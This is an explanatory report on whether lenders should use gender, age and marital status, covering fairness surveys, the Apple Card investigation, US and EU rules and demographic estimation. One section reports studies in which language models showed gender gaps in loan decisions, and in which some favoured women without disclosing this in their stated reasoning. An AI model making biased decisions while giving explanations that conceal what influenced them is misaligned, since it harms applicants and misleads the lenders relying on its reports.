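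Ovchinnikov concludes that the law should let lenders both collect and use gender. The evidence for collecting it is stronger than the evidence for using it, since several of the improvements did not need gender as an input to the final model. The simulation also uses only one lender's data, and in the Spanish study a model without gender treated women and men almost alike.

### Loan decisions by language models

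Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can judge applications written in ordinary sentences. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models on loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States. The applications included the applicant's gender, and the American ones also included marital status. The researchers wrote the same facts in several formats, from bare lists to sentences such as "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan".

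When the models received the facts as a plain list of fields, none beat a simple statistical formula. Several approved or refused nearly everyone, which made them look fair to women and men but left them useless to a lender. Among qualified German applicants, a model trained for financial work approved women and men at rates that differed by 16 percentage points, and one of Google's Gemma models had a 17-point gap in the American data. Changing the format changed both the accuracy and the gaps.

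These figures are weak evidence of bias, because the tests were small. Random decisions produced gaps of 38 points in the German data and 35 in the American data, larger than those any language model produced. Azime and colleagues also used models from 2023 and 2024, far behind those available in late 2026. They did not remove gender from the applications or measure gaps by marital status.

The favoured group differs between other studies. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) reports that some models consistently favoured older and male loan applicants. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that five models favoured women in loan decisions without mentioning gender in their written reasoning. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), which tested race, a model was given 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, one with a typically White name and the other with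 a typically Black name, and made the same decision on both in all but 22 pairs. A lender can't assume that different models will behave the same way, or rely on a model's explanation to reveal what influenced its decision.

Gender is also harder to remove from a written application than from a form with a separate field for it. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* that signs of a writer's race, gender and age consistently affected models' answers on topics such as salaries and government benefits. They did not test loans, but an applicant's letter could contain similar signs, such as a mention of maternity leave, even after a lender removed the word "wife".

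### The Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state. Customer service could not explain the difference, and he blamed a sexist algorithm. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's.

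Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, replied that it did not know applicants' gender or marital status when it made its decisions. According to 9to5Mac, a technology news site, the bank suggested that a spouse could have a thin credit record because her existing cards were extra cards on her partner's account. Within days, the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands', which may have made the original limits look even more arbitrary.

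For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services analysed decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, reviewed thousands of pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. It found no unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or resulting from a neutral rule. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

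The regulator also explained why spouses could get different limits. Many couples believed that sharing their money entitled them to the same credit, but the bank judged each person's own record. One spouse might be named on the mortgage and hold several cards, while the other had a single card. The Apple Card did not let customers add a spouse to their account, so both had to apply separately and could then compare their limits.

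When the New York State Department of Financial Services asked, the bank could give lawful reasons for its decision on every person who had complained. It had not given those reasons to the customers, because the law required an explanation only when a lender refused credit. The bank had also made customers wait six months to appeal their credit limit, but it dropped that rule within days of the complaints on Twitter. The department later criticised both the lack of transparency and the six-month wait.

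A wife who sees only two numbers can't tell whether the bank used her sex, a proxy for it, or a short credit history. The bank's statement that it didn't know her gender rules out only the first. The loyalty card example shows why someone might stay suspicious even if the bank is telling the truth.

The New York report's finding about equivalent applicants gives good reason to think that the bank applied the same standards to women and men, but less reason to think that its risk estimates were equally accurate for both. Coots and colleagues point out that an audit that adjusts for everything a gender-blind model takes into account will find that gender has no effect on the decisions, even when the model overestimates women's risk. The New York report does not list what its analysis adjusted for or compare the bank's returns on lending to women and men.

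People can also object to the financial records used in these decisions. The regulator acknowledged that lawful measures such as income and credit history can carry past discrimination into new decisions, so a bank that had never discriminated could still give a wife a lower credit limit than her husband.

### Which objections does a blind model answer?

Removing sex and marital status from a lender's model addresses the objection to having either counted directly against an applicant. If the lender doesn't collect this information at all, that also satisfies people who think their marriage is none of the lender's business. A person can reasonably value these gains even if a model that used the information would have offered her a cheaper loan.

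People who object to being judged by group averages may gain less than they expect from the removal of gender. The invented lender no longer groups applicants by gender, but it now groups them by whether they have a certain shopping card. That may be worse, because an applicant knows she is a woman and can ask whether it counted, but she is unlikely to ask about the card.

Removing gender from a lending model may narrow the gap between women and men, widen it or leave it unchanged, depending on which group defaults more and what other information the lender has. The only way to find out is to compare the results for the two groups. Someone who wants women to get a fair share of loans should ask for this comparison as well as the removal of gender.

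Removing gender from an application form doesn't prevent lenders from inferring it, and may encourage them to. A lender that can't ask about gender has more reason to estimate it, whether for an honest purpose, such as checking for bias, or a dishonest one. A ban on estimating gender would not stop a model from using loyalty card data as a proxy for it, because the model does this without producing an estimate that anyone could find.

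A lender can address more of these objections if it keeps gender out of individual decisions but stores it separately to test the results. If the test shows that women are overcharged, the lender can look for better information, such as rent payments. If it finds none, it has to either keep overcharging women or use their gender openly. The second option is illegal in the United States.

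## Do people still object once they know the consequences?

Most people who tell a pollster that lenders should not use gender have probably never heard that leaving it out can make loans more expensive for women. Some might change their minds if they knew. Researchers have tested how people react to this kind of information, but mostly for bail decisions in the United States, and more often for race than gender.

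### A score based on the features people accept

Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), turn people's objections to single features into a score for a whole model. They ask a group of people whether it is fair to use each feature, then count the people who accept every feature the model uses:

procedural fairness of F = |⋂ U_f| / |U|

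Here F is the set of features in the model, U is everyone who answered, and U_f is the set of people who accept feature f. The symbol ⋂ means that a person counts only if they accept every feature in F.

Suppose ten people, numbered 1 to 10, judge an invented loan model with three features.

| Feature | People who think it fair to use |
|---|---|
| Income | 1 to 9 |
| Missed payments | 1 to 7, and 10 |
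| Gender | 1, 2 and 8 |
| Gender, if it makes predictions more accurate | 1 to 5, and 8 |
| Gender, even if it increases disparity between groups | 1 |

A model that uses income and missed payments scores 0.7, because persons 1 to 7 accept both. Adding gender lowers the score to 0.2, because only persons 1 and 2 accept all three features. Person 8 also accepts gender but rejects missed payments.

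The last two rows show the other versions of the score. If a feature makes the model more accurate, the accuracy version counts the people who accept the feature for that reason. In the example this raises the score to 0.5, assuming that nobody changes their mind about income or missed payments. If a feature increases the disparity in results between groups, the disparity version counts only the people who accept it anyway. This gives 0.1 if gender is the only such feature. Using gender might well increase both accuracy and disparity. The lender would then have scores of 0.5 and 0.1, but nobody would have asked the ten people whether they accept a feature that does both.

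Adding a feature can never raise the score. A model with no features gets a perfect 1, even though it has to make the same prediction about everyone. Someone who rejects one feature out of fifty counts the same as someone who rejects all fifty, so the score is a strict test of consent but a poor measure of how strongly people object.

### Does accuracy make a feature acceptable?

The same researchers had tried out the idea two years earlier in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2016). They asked 100 American workers on Mechanical Turk about nine features that a court might use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The table shows how many workers considered each of four of these features fair to use.

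| Feature | Fair to use | Fair if it improves accuracy | Fair if it makes Black people more likely to be rated high-risk than White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

*Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2020) correctly cites the increases for gender and race. These figures come from this small survey, not from the 2018 paper's larger one, which had 200 respondents per feature and whose results appear only as a graph.

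Acceptance of using gender more than doubled when people supposed that it improved accuracy, but 45% still thought using it was unfair. The workers answered the three questions one after another, so some may have thought their answers should differ.

The 2018 paper reports that in the Florida court data behind the survey, adding age made predictions considerably more accurate, but the remaining features, including gender and race, then contributed little. Gender's effect on accuracy therefore did little to justify this extra support. In the 2016 analysis, the most accurate model was right about 68% of the time, but only 12% of the workers accepted all its features. A model that used only the number of prior offences was right 63% of the time, and 95% accepted it. A court choosing between them would have to weigh five more correct predictions in every hundred against much wider disapproval.

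None of the three questions covered the possibility that leaving a feature out harms a disadvantaged group.

### The experiment by Nyarko, Goel and Sommers

In July 2020, Nyarko and colleagues presented that possibility to part of a sample of 1,009 American adults, which matched the population by sex, age and ethnicity. Everyone read about a computer tool that estimates how dangerous a defendant would be to the public if released before trial. Half then chose between a tool that ignored race (blind) and one that considered it (aware), and the other half made the same choice about gender. They also said whether their preference was strong or slight.

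Among people who received no further information, 90% preferred the race-blind tool, most of them strongly, and 65% preferred the gender-blind tool. Only 126 of the 1,009 people were in this group, about 63 for each question, so the gender figure could easily be ten points too high or too low.

Another 120 people first read a short summary of some experts' views. In the version about race, the experts pointed out that police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let White men go for the same ones. Three earlier arrests are therefore weaker evidence of danger in a Black man than in a White man. A race-blind tool treats the two records alike, so it overestimates the risk from Black defendants and underestimates the risk from White ones. In the version about gender, the experts said that a gender-blind tool overestimates the risk from women because it ignores that they are much less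 likely than men to commit violent crimes. In both versions, the experts called the blind tool discriminatory.

Nyarko and colleagues scored the answers from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the aware tool). The average for race, estimated from the percentages, was about −2.2 among people who had read nothing extra. Among those who had read the summary, the averages for race and gender were both close to 0. The shift on race is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the shift on gender was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). An average of 0 could mean that most people had become indifferent, or that they were evenly split between strong supporters and strong opponents.

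The researchers repeated the comparison in August and September 2020 with 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers. Both groups' preferences were similar to the public's and shifted by a similar amount. This surprised the researchers, who had seen lawyers among the most vocal supporters of blind decisions.

Another 613 members of the public saw release numbers instead of an argument. The blind tool always released 50 out of 100 defendants in each group. Depending on the version, the aware tool released anywhere from 30 out of 100 women and 70 out of 100 men to 70 women and 30 men. The versions about race used the same numbers for Black and White defendants. Support for the aware tool increased with the number of women or Black defendants it released. For race, however, support stayed below the level among readers of the experts' argument, even when the aware tool released 70 out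 of 100 Black defendants.

When people were told that the tool using race released fewer Black defendants than the race-blind one, they answered almost exactly as they did without any information. Apparently, they had already assumed that using race would disadvantage Black people. By contrast, some people who favoured using gender already expected it to help women.

### Principle or results?

Nyarko and colleagues also asked people which of two reasons for keeping the tool blind was closer to their own view. The first was that it is wrong to categorise people by race or gender, because everyone deserves to be treated as an individual. The second was that using race or gender could lead to more Black or female defendants being detained. These reasons roughly match the legal principles of anticlassification and antisubordination, respectively. Of the people who had read nothing extra, 25%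 chose the second reason, compared with 32% of those who had read extra material.

The experts' argument had more effect on readers who chose the results-based reason, but on race it also affected those who chose the principled reason. Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people favour blind tools to protect disadvantaged groups, not because they think using race or gender is always wrong.

In their own explanations, many people who preferred the race-aware tool after reading the argument wrote that it would predict better. Only two clearly said they wanted it because it would release more Black defendants. The argument was that a race-blind tool makes inaccurate predictions from a Black man's arrest record. Someone who believes in treating people as individuals can accept this without giving up that principle, because a tool that accounts for how the man came to be arrested may predict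 his behavior more accurately.

This may also be why the argument had more effect than the numbers. A tool that releases 70 Black defendants and 30 White defendants out of 100 might be correcting an error or favouring one group, and the numbers alone don't show which. Nyarko and colleagues suggest instead that people found the examples in the argument easier to relate to.

Asking people to choose between two reasons was a crude test, because both were reasons against using race or gender. People who had just chosen the tool that used these traits had to pick a reason for a position they had rejected.

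### Choosing between two imperfect models

People held more firmly to the view that a model should ignore race in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020). Each of 502 Mechanical Turk workers compared two bail models, neither of which was fair in every respect. In some pairs, one model used race and treated Black and White defendants equally on one measure, while the other ignored race but did not treat them equally on that measure.

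According to Nyarko and colleagues' summary, participants generally preferred the blind model even when it was more accurate for one race than the other, or when it gave the two races different chances of bail. They were split when the blind model had unequal false positive rates, meaning it rated harmless defendants as dangerous more often for one race than the other.

These results can be reconciled with the 2020 experiment. In both studies, people seem to have been most willing to give up blindness when they thought it led to mistakes about particular defendants. A false positive is clearly a mistake, and it can put a harmless person in jail. Different chances of bail can result from real differences in risk, so they don't prove that the blind model misjudged anyone. Neither research team tested this explanation directly.

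### Correcting an error or favouring a group

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) examined what people think of a system that openly favours disadvantaged groups. They ran one experiment about job interviews and one about bail, with 1,193 Americans in total. Some participants read about a "fair" algorithm, which was equally likely to recommend people from any group. Some read about an affirmative algorithm, which prioritised members of historically marginalised groups over similar people from other groups, and some read about a discriminatory algorithm, which did the reverse. The rest read nothing about how the algorithm treated different groups.

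Participants rated the fair algorithm highest in both experiments. In the job interview experiment, they rated the affirmative algorithm above the discriminatory one, but in the bail experiment they rated the two about equally badly. The more liberal participants were, the more they supported the affirmative hiring algorithm, while in the bail experiment non-White participants rated the affirmative algorithm higher than White participants did. Women's and men's ratings did not differ measurably in either experiment.

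Some participants in the 2025 experiments first read two paragraphs about past and present discrimination. This made no measurable difference to their ratings, whereas the experts' argument in the 2020 experiment did have an effect. This is probably because the two texts made different points. The 2025 participants read that society had treated some groups badly, but not that an algorithm would misjudge people if it ignored group membership.

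A lender's description of an aware model could therefore matter a great deal. The lender could describe the same loan decisions as "We give women priority," which sounds like the affirmative algorithm, or as "Our old model overestimated women's risk, and this one doesn't," which sounds like the experts' argument. The second description is honest only if the lender has checked that women default less often than the old model predicted.

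The Lima study provides little evidence about gender because the descriptions did not name any groups. When Lima and colleagues asked who had been marginalised, about 82% of participants mentioned racial minorities and only 23% mentioned women or men.

### When people see that groups differ

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked whether people still want equal results when they know that groups differ. Their participants judged systems for detecting cancer in two unnamed races. In one example, a model trained only on Race A was right 88% of the time, and a model trained only on Race B was right 78% of the time. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems:

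| Final system | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Difference kept | 88% | 78% |

Participants preferred equal accuracy when they had no information about such a difference or knew there was none. When they saw a difference, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept it.

That choice is strange because, compared with the system that is right 88% of the time for everyone, keeping the difference is worse for Race B and no better for Race A. The evidence that people preferred it to the 88% system was fairly weak, but the evidence that they preferred it to the 83% system was stronger. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the first pair of figures as an anchor and judged everything else against it. If so, telling people about group differences can change their idea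 of fairness without giving them a good reason to change it.

The study's scenario is also not a close match for a lending decision. It varied how accurate the models were, not how common cancer was in each group. Varying cancer rates would have been closer to varying default rates. The researchers collected the answers in the winter of 2023–24, and the 85 people in the analysis were mostly young, well educated and familiar with machine learning.

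### Accuracy and bias in a mortgage decision

For *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues surveyed 777 Americans between April and August 2025 about mortgages, health insurance, hiring and prison sentences. In the mortgage case, an AI predicted which borrowers would default, and the bank charged higher-risk borrowers more interest. The AI also favoured brunettes, and its developer could reduce this bias only by making the AI less accurate.

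Participants chose from four options, ranging from strong favouritism with otherwise correct results to no favouritism with highly incorrect ones. In the mortgage case, 75% chose one of the two options that put accuracy first, including 43% who accepted strong favouritism. In the other three cases, between 68% and 80% put accuracy first.

The study asked about hair colour, so it does not show that three quarters of Americans would let a bank favour men for the sake of accuracy. Banks have no history of refusing people loans because of their hair colour, and the researchers chose it partly to keep such associations out of people's answers. They also deliberately wrote "favors" instead of a harsher word. Several participants thought it less harmful to favour one group than to marginalise another, though the two can have the same effect when a lender compares applicants. The alternative was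 also extreme, because removing the bias completely meant highly incorrect results for everyone.

The written answers are more useful than the percentages. Many participants saw inaccuracy as a kind of unfairness, and one worried that "low-risk clients might pay too much". A woman who repays reliably could make a similar complaint about a lender that ignores gender. Marital status appeared in the mortgage case only in a list of data about past applicants, and the researchers did not ask whether the AI should use it.

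### Do the bail results apply to loans?

People would probably be harder to persuade about gender in lending than in bail decisions. The experts' claim about women in the bail experiment was easy to believe because most people already know that men commit more violent crime. Few people know that women default slightly less often on some loans, and the reason is much less obvious. Since people care so much about relevance, many would probably want an explanation before they accepted the figures.

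The little evidence from lending suggests the same. Kiviat's respondents rated gender as unfair to use even after reading that it helped with predictions. In the British experiment with real payments, greater accuracy reduced the objection to Bank B but did not remove it. Nobody in either study read that a gender-blind lender might overcharge women, which is the information most likely to change their minds.

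Personal experience may matter too. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* reports that people's experience of bail decisions affected which features they thought were fair to use in them. Far more people have applied for a loan than have had a bail hearing, and people a bank has turned down may be less open to an argument about average default rates.

Nyarko and colleagues propose that policymakers compare a blind and an aware version of a model, and use the aware one only if it benefits the protected group. This could be awkward in lending. On the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, an aware model would have helped women but not Black borrowers, so the lender might use gender and leave out race. A man who paid more as a result could reasonably ask why the lender considers his gender only when doing so helps somebody else. American law would also forbid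 the lender from using gender this way.

In the 2016 survey, which is the closest evidence on age, acceptance of using age rose from 44% to 61% when it improved accuracy. This was a smaller increase than for gender, but from a higher starting point. The argument about protecting a disadvantaged group is harder to apply to age, because both young and old applicants can have trouble getting credit. If people under 25 defaulted more often in a lender's data, an aware model would make their loans more expensive, and learning this might strengthen the objections of people who sympathise with the young.

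None of these experiments tested marital status. Using it could also have unwelcome consequences, since the model might well favour married applicants. The experts' kind of argument is more promising for the divorced borrowers in the Spanish microloan data, whom the blind model seemed to underrate. If a lender could show that adding marital status corrected this, some people who now object might accept it. Others would still object that their divorce is none of the bank's business, which a fairer result would not address.

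### Considered views or moved answers?

A short text can change people's answers by giving them relevant information they didn't have, or by making one answer seem like the right one to give. Both probably happened to some extent in the 2020 experiment.

Several results suggest that people were thinking about what they read. Their support rose and fell with the number of women or Black defendants the aware tool would release. Lawyers and computer scientists responded much as the public did, although they are presumably harder to persuade with a brief argument about law or algorithms. The paragraphs about discrimination that people read in the 2025 study had no measurable effect, so people don't just agree with whatever a researcher shows them.

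However, the summary in the 2020 experiment was one-sided. It presented the argument as the view of experts and called the blind tool discriminatory, and participants saw no argument for blindness. They answered immediately afterwards, and the researchers did not ask them again later. A text of the same length about how governments have misused racial data might have moved the average back towards −2.

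Participants also had only two tools to choose from. If police arrest Black men for trivial offences, a court could give less weight to trivial arrests, which would reduce the error without giving the tool anyone's race. A lender could look for better financial information first. Someone who knew about these alternatives might accept that the blind model is flawed and still oppose the aware one.

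Many objections to the use of gender seem to depend partly on what people believe will happen, but the experiments cannot show how many people would drop the objection after hearing both sides. In a better test, researchers would describe a real loan model, explain who would pay more and who would pay less if it used gender, age or marital status, and present the best arguments for and against. They would also include the option of collecting better financial data, and ask the same people again a month later.

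## Will people disclose demographic data so that systems can be checked for bias?

To measure unequal results directly, someone has to hold each applicant's gender, age or marital status. For example, if a lender approves 1,400 of 2,000 applicants, 1,000 of them women and 1,000 men, it could have approved 700 women and 700 men, or 500 women and 900 men. The total doesn't show which unless someone recorded each applicant's gender. But a woman who is asked her gender on a loan form can't tell whether her answer will go to an auditor or affect the decision.

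Age causes the least trouble, because lenders usually ask for a date of birth anyway. The conflict is mainly about gender and marital status.

### What makes people willing to share?

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Demographic Data Study* surveyed 4,046 adults in the United Kingdom in December 2022 and early January 2023. It found that 65% would be comfortable giving a third-party organisation details such as their gender or ethnicity to help organisations check whether their services are fair, while 10% would be uncomfortable. Of those surveyed, 72% had filled in a form asking for such details when applying for a job.

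A forced-choice experiment then tested which conditions mattered to respondents. Each respondent saw five pairs of hypothetical data requests and picked the one they preferred from each pair. For example, a request could be for a person's age group, to help a bank test whether it lends fairly. A university would hold the data in de-identified form, and only the respondent would decide how they could be used. The researchers randomly varied five things: the type of information, the organisation and its purpose, who held the data, whether the data were identifiable and shared with the organisation under test, and who controlled their use.

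The table shows how much some of these conditions changed the chance that people picked a request.

| Condition | Compared with | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Age group | Ethnicity | +3.2 |
| Sex | Ethnicity | +3.1 (may be chance) |
| Sexuality | Ethnicity | −9.7 |
| Hospital testing a diagnostic tool | Car insurer testing its prices | +13.2 |
| Bank testing its loan decisions | Car insurer testing its prices | −0.1 (may be chance) |
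| National statistics agency holds the data | Large technology company holds them | +13.1 |
| Consumer rights organisation holds the data | Large technology company holds them | +10.3 |
| Private database on the person's own device | Large technology company holds the data | +5.4 |
| De-identified and shared with the organisation under test | Identifiable and shared with it | +7.7 |
| Identifiable but not shared with it | Identifiable and shared with it | +4.1 |
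| Only the respondent controls the use | The organisation under test controls it | +8.2 |
| Ordinary citizens control the use | The organisation under test controls it | −3.3 |

(The study's text names consumer rights organisations as the favourite holder of the data, but its own figures put the statistics agency first. The gap between them could be due to chance.)

Sex and age were among the details people were more willing to disclose. The purpose of the request was a bigger obstacle. People were no more willing to help a bank, a credit reference agency or a technology company checking its advertising than to help a car insurer, and they preferred to help hospitals, employers and public bodies. The study did not include marital status.

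People wanted to control their data themselves rather than have a committee do it. Control by a group of independent experts was no more popular than control by the organisation being tested. Respondents who were uncomfortable with sharing preferred the organisation to either experts or ordinary citizens. Perhaps they thought a committee would give more strangers access to their data, but respondents were not asked about this.

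These figures measure which of two requests people prefer, so many people might still refuse a request that includes a popular condition. The 65% figure is a better guide to willingness to share data, though nobody in the survey handed any over.

When respondents described their concerns in their own words, they mostly mentioned data falling into the wrong hands, identity theft, hacking, resale and use without permission. The common answers did not separately include a lender secretly using their gender in its decision, although "use without permission" may cover it. A bank that promises only to keep gender out of its model would therefore not address most of these concerns.

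### Who holds back?

Women and older people ask for more money before they will share financial data. In *Nothing to hide?*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Armantier, Doerr and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 1,106 American heads of household in January 2022. Respondents imagined that a credit card company had accepted them and was offering a bonus for access to their full bank history from the past year. Fewer than half of the women would share it even for $5,000, the highest amount offered. The share of men who would was about 10 percentage points higher.

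After adjustment for income, education and other characteristics, women were about 15 percentage points more likely than men to turn down anything below $2,500. The difference was about 8 points for location and social media data. For bank history, each extra year of age raised the likelihood of refusing such offers by about 0.7 points, so a 60-year-old was roughly 20 points more likely to refuse than a 30-year-old.

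Women in the survey worried more than men about their data becoming public and about their personal safety, and were less willing to take financial risks. But the measured differences in attitudes explained only about 40% of the gap between women and men. Older respondents worried less about safety than younger ones, and agreed more strongly that their data were "nobody's business".

A year of bank records reveals far more than a ticked box for gender, so these results don't show that women would refuse to take part in a bias check. In the British survey, women and men had similar preferences about which types of data to share. The American results are more relevant to the earlier remedy, in which a lender improves its predictions with better financial information instead of using gender. If women are less willing to share that information, the remedy will work less well for them.

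Armantier and colleagues also tested whether a privacy law would reassure people. A random half of the sample read about California's law, which lets people see and delete what a company holds about them, stop it from selling the data, and sue for up to $750 after a breach. They then answered as if the law applied in their own state. On average, this made no difference to how much they asked for.

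Just over half of those who read about the law (55%) agreed that it would give them more confidence, and this group did ask for less. Armantier and colleagues treat this as evidence that regulation can increase willingness to share. That seems too strong, since people who find a privacy law reassuring may already have been more relaxed about sharing. Women agreed with the statement more than men did, but the law did not measurably narrow the gap between them.

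### Why missing answers can mislead

If some people decline to state their gender, a bias check becomes less precise, and it becomes misleading if their results differ from those of the people who answer.

Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 women and 750 of 1,000 men, then asks all the applicants for their gender. Among approved applicants, 80% of both women and men answer. Among refused applicants, 60% of the men answer but only 40% of the women do, because more of the women suspect that their gender counted against them. The lender now has answers from 680 women, of whom 82% got a loan, and from 750 men, of whom 80% did. Women seem to have done slightly better, although their actual approval rate was five percentage points lower.

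Asking for demographic data before the decision would stop the result from influencing who answers, but that is also when applicants have the most reason to be suspicious of the question.

### What may American lenders ask?

American law addresses the suspicion mainly by barring lenders from asking about sex. But for loans to buy or refinance a main home, lenders must ask for the applicant's sex, race, ethnicity, marital status and age for monitoring.

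When a lender asks non-mortgage applicants for their sex, race, religion or national origin to test its own compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, CFPB rules require it to tell them why it wants the information and that they don't have to answer. It must also tell them that federal law forbids it to discriminate based on an answer or a refusal to answer. If the lender will fill in some missing answers from applicants' appearance or surnames, it must disclose that too. An applicant who declines to state her race may therefore still have a guess recorded in her file.

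The self-test exception does not cover marital status, so the limits on asking about it apply even when a lender is checking whether divorced applicants get worse terms. However, an application form may ask people to choose a title such as Miss or Mrs if it makes clear that this is optional, and some of those titles reveal marital status.

A lender might avoid testing itself for fear of producing evidence for a lawsuit. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, applicants and government agencies generally can't obtain the results of a self-test to use in a case under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if the lender corrects any likely violation. The protection covers only tests that create new information, such as sending in fictitious applicants or surveying real ones, and not statistical analysis of existing loan files. A lender that guesses gender from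 the names on file therefore probably gets no protection.

The protection also ends if the lender voluntarily shows any part of the results to an applicant, an agency or the public, though the lender may share them with an outside auditor. A lender that publishes its results to win customers' trust therefore loses this protection.

The July 2026 rule change, which removed disparate impact from Regulation B, may have weakened the exception that lets lenders ask about sex for a self-test. A self-test has to measure compliance with the Act or the regulation, and a neutral model that disadvantages women no longer breaks the regulation. A lender could still ask about sex to look for disparate treatment, including the deliberate use of proxies for sex, but it is less clear that it could ask only to measure unequal results. This is an inference from reading the two rules together, and the lawsuits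 against the change could make it irrelevant.

Many small-business lenders, by contrast, will have to ask for the sex, race and ethnicity of the main owners of businesses that apply for credit. A revised CFPB rule on this took effect on 30 June 2026, but lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply.

### What Europe changed in July 2026

In Europe, the GDPR's limits on special categories of data make it hard to check whether a system disadvantages groups such as disabled applicants. The AI Act of 2024 created an exception for bias checks, but only for developers of high-risk systems.

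The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a wider one. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, such as a bank that buys a credit model, and developers and users of other AI systems. Lawmakers reasoned that users can cause bias too, and that systems outside the high-risk list can also shut people out of services. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, but the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring start on 2 December 2027. Developers of credit models can therefore start testing for bias before they have to.

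Under Article 4a of the EU AI Act, an organisation may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must put technical limits on reuse, secure the data, restrict and document access, and not share the data with other parties. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The EU's data protection bodies urged lawmakers in January 2026 to keep such processing "strictly necessary", the National Law Review reports, and the final text uses those words.

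Sex, age and marital status are not special categories of personal data, so a European lender that wants to compare its results for women and men doesn't usually need Article 4a. The lender does need a lawful ground under the ordinary GDPR rules and must collect no more data than the check requires. Article 4a becomes relevant when a lender wants to know whether women from an ethnic minority do worse than other women.

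British respondents preferred a statistics agency or a university to hold their data, but this may be hard to arrange because the article forbids organisations that rely on it from transferring sensitive data to other parties or giving them access. The article does not specify whether a contractor working only on the organisation's instructions counts as another party.

### Guessing from names and addresses

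A lender that can't ask applicants for demographic data can estimate it. To estimate race, American regulators and lenders use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with their address.

Take an invented country with two groups, Black and White. Of the people with a certain surname, 60% are Black and 40% are White. An applicant with that surname lives in a district that is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 3 in 10,000 of its White residents. The method multiplies the two clues for each group:

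Black: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

White: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or 33%, down from 60% based on the surname alone. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people with this surname are no more likely than anyone else to live in that district, which will be wrong where relatives settle near each other.

Gender estimates usually rely on first names. If 95% of people with a given name are women, an auditor can count each of them as 0.95 of a woman and 0.05 of a man, or label them all as women. Coots and colleagues, whose audit found that a gender-blind lender overcharged women, used fractional counts, then repeated the analysis with the single most likely label and got much the same results. This suggests that the choice of counting method made little difference, but it doesn't show whether the name data were accurate, because both analyses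 used the same data.

Errors in inferring people's gender usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60% of 1,000 women and 70% of 1,000 men, and an audit that infers gender from first names mislabels one person in ten in each group. The 1,000 people labelled as women include 100 men, so their approval rate is 61%. The rate for those labelled as men is 69%. The measured gap is therefore 8 points instead of 10. When the groups are the same size and a share e of each is mislabelled at random, the measured gap is (1 − 2e) times the true one.

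Errors in estimating race or gender from names and addresses can be systematic. Reference lists may lack names from other countries, so the estimates will be worst for immigrants, who may also be refused more often because they have short credit records. Some names change from mostly male to mostly female within a generation. A woman who takes her husband's surname gets a race estimate based on his ancestry. These errors can shrink, exaggerate or even reverse the measured gap between groups. Names and addresses also reveal very little about marital status, so this method is of little use for comparing married and divorced applicants.

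People are much less comfortable with having their characteristics predicted than with being asked for them. Of the British respondents, 36% were comfortable with an organisation using information it already held to predict their characteristics for a fairness test, and 23% were uncomfortable. Prediction may not explain the whole drop from 65%, because the earlier question involved a third party and this one did not. In their written answers, respondents commonly worried that prediction is intrusive and that it would be inaccurate or unfair.

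The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation ran a second forced-choice experiment on such predictions. People were 8 points less likely to choose a prediction based on their full name than one based on their postcode. The gap was 18 points for social media use and 26 points for a photograph of their face. But a postcode is almost useless for predicting sex, since most neighbourhoods have similar numbers of women and men.

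Respondents also wanted to know about the prediction, and were 9 points less likely to choose a request if the organisation would keep the prediction secret. But they liked a private notice less if the organisation would also publish a statement on its website. Some may have thought the statement would reveal something about them, though the organisation would only have told the public that such predictions took place.

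To check whether a blind model is fair to women, an auditor using estimation must infer each person's gender, which people object to when companies do it for commercial reasons. The best defence is that a wrong guess in an audit does not directly harm the person concerned, because the audit only compares groups. That defence holds only as long as the lender keeps the estimates away from its pricing and marketing staff.

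### Whom does each arrangement ask people to trust?

Applicants who volunteer their gender to the lender have to trust the lender itself, because it holds both their answers and their loan applications, and only its own controls keep the two apart. An outside inspector can reduce the need for trust by checking which features the model takes as inputs and who has opened the file of answers. Applicants who remain unconvinced can decline to answer, but if many do, the bias check may mislead in the way described above.

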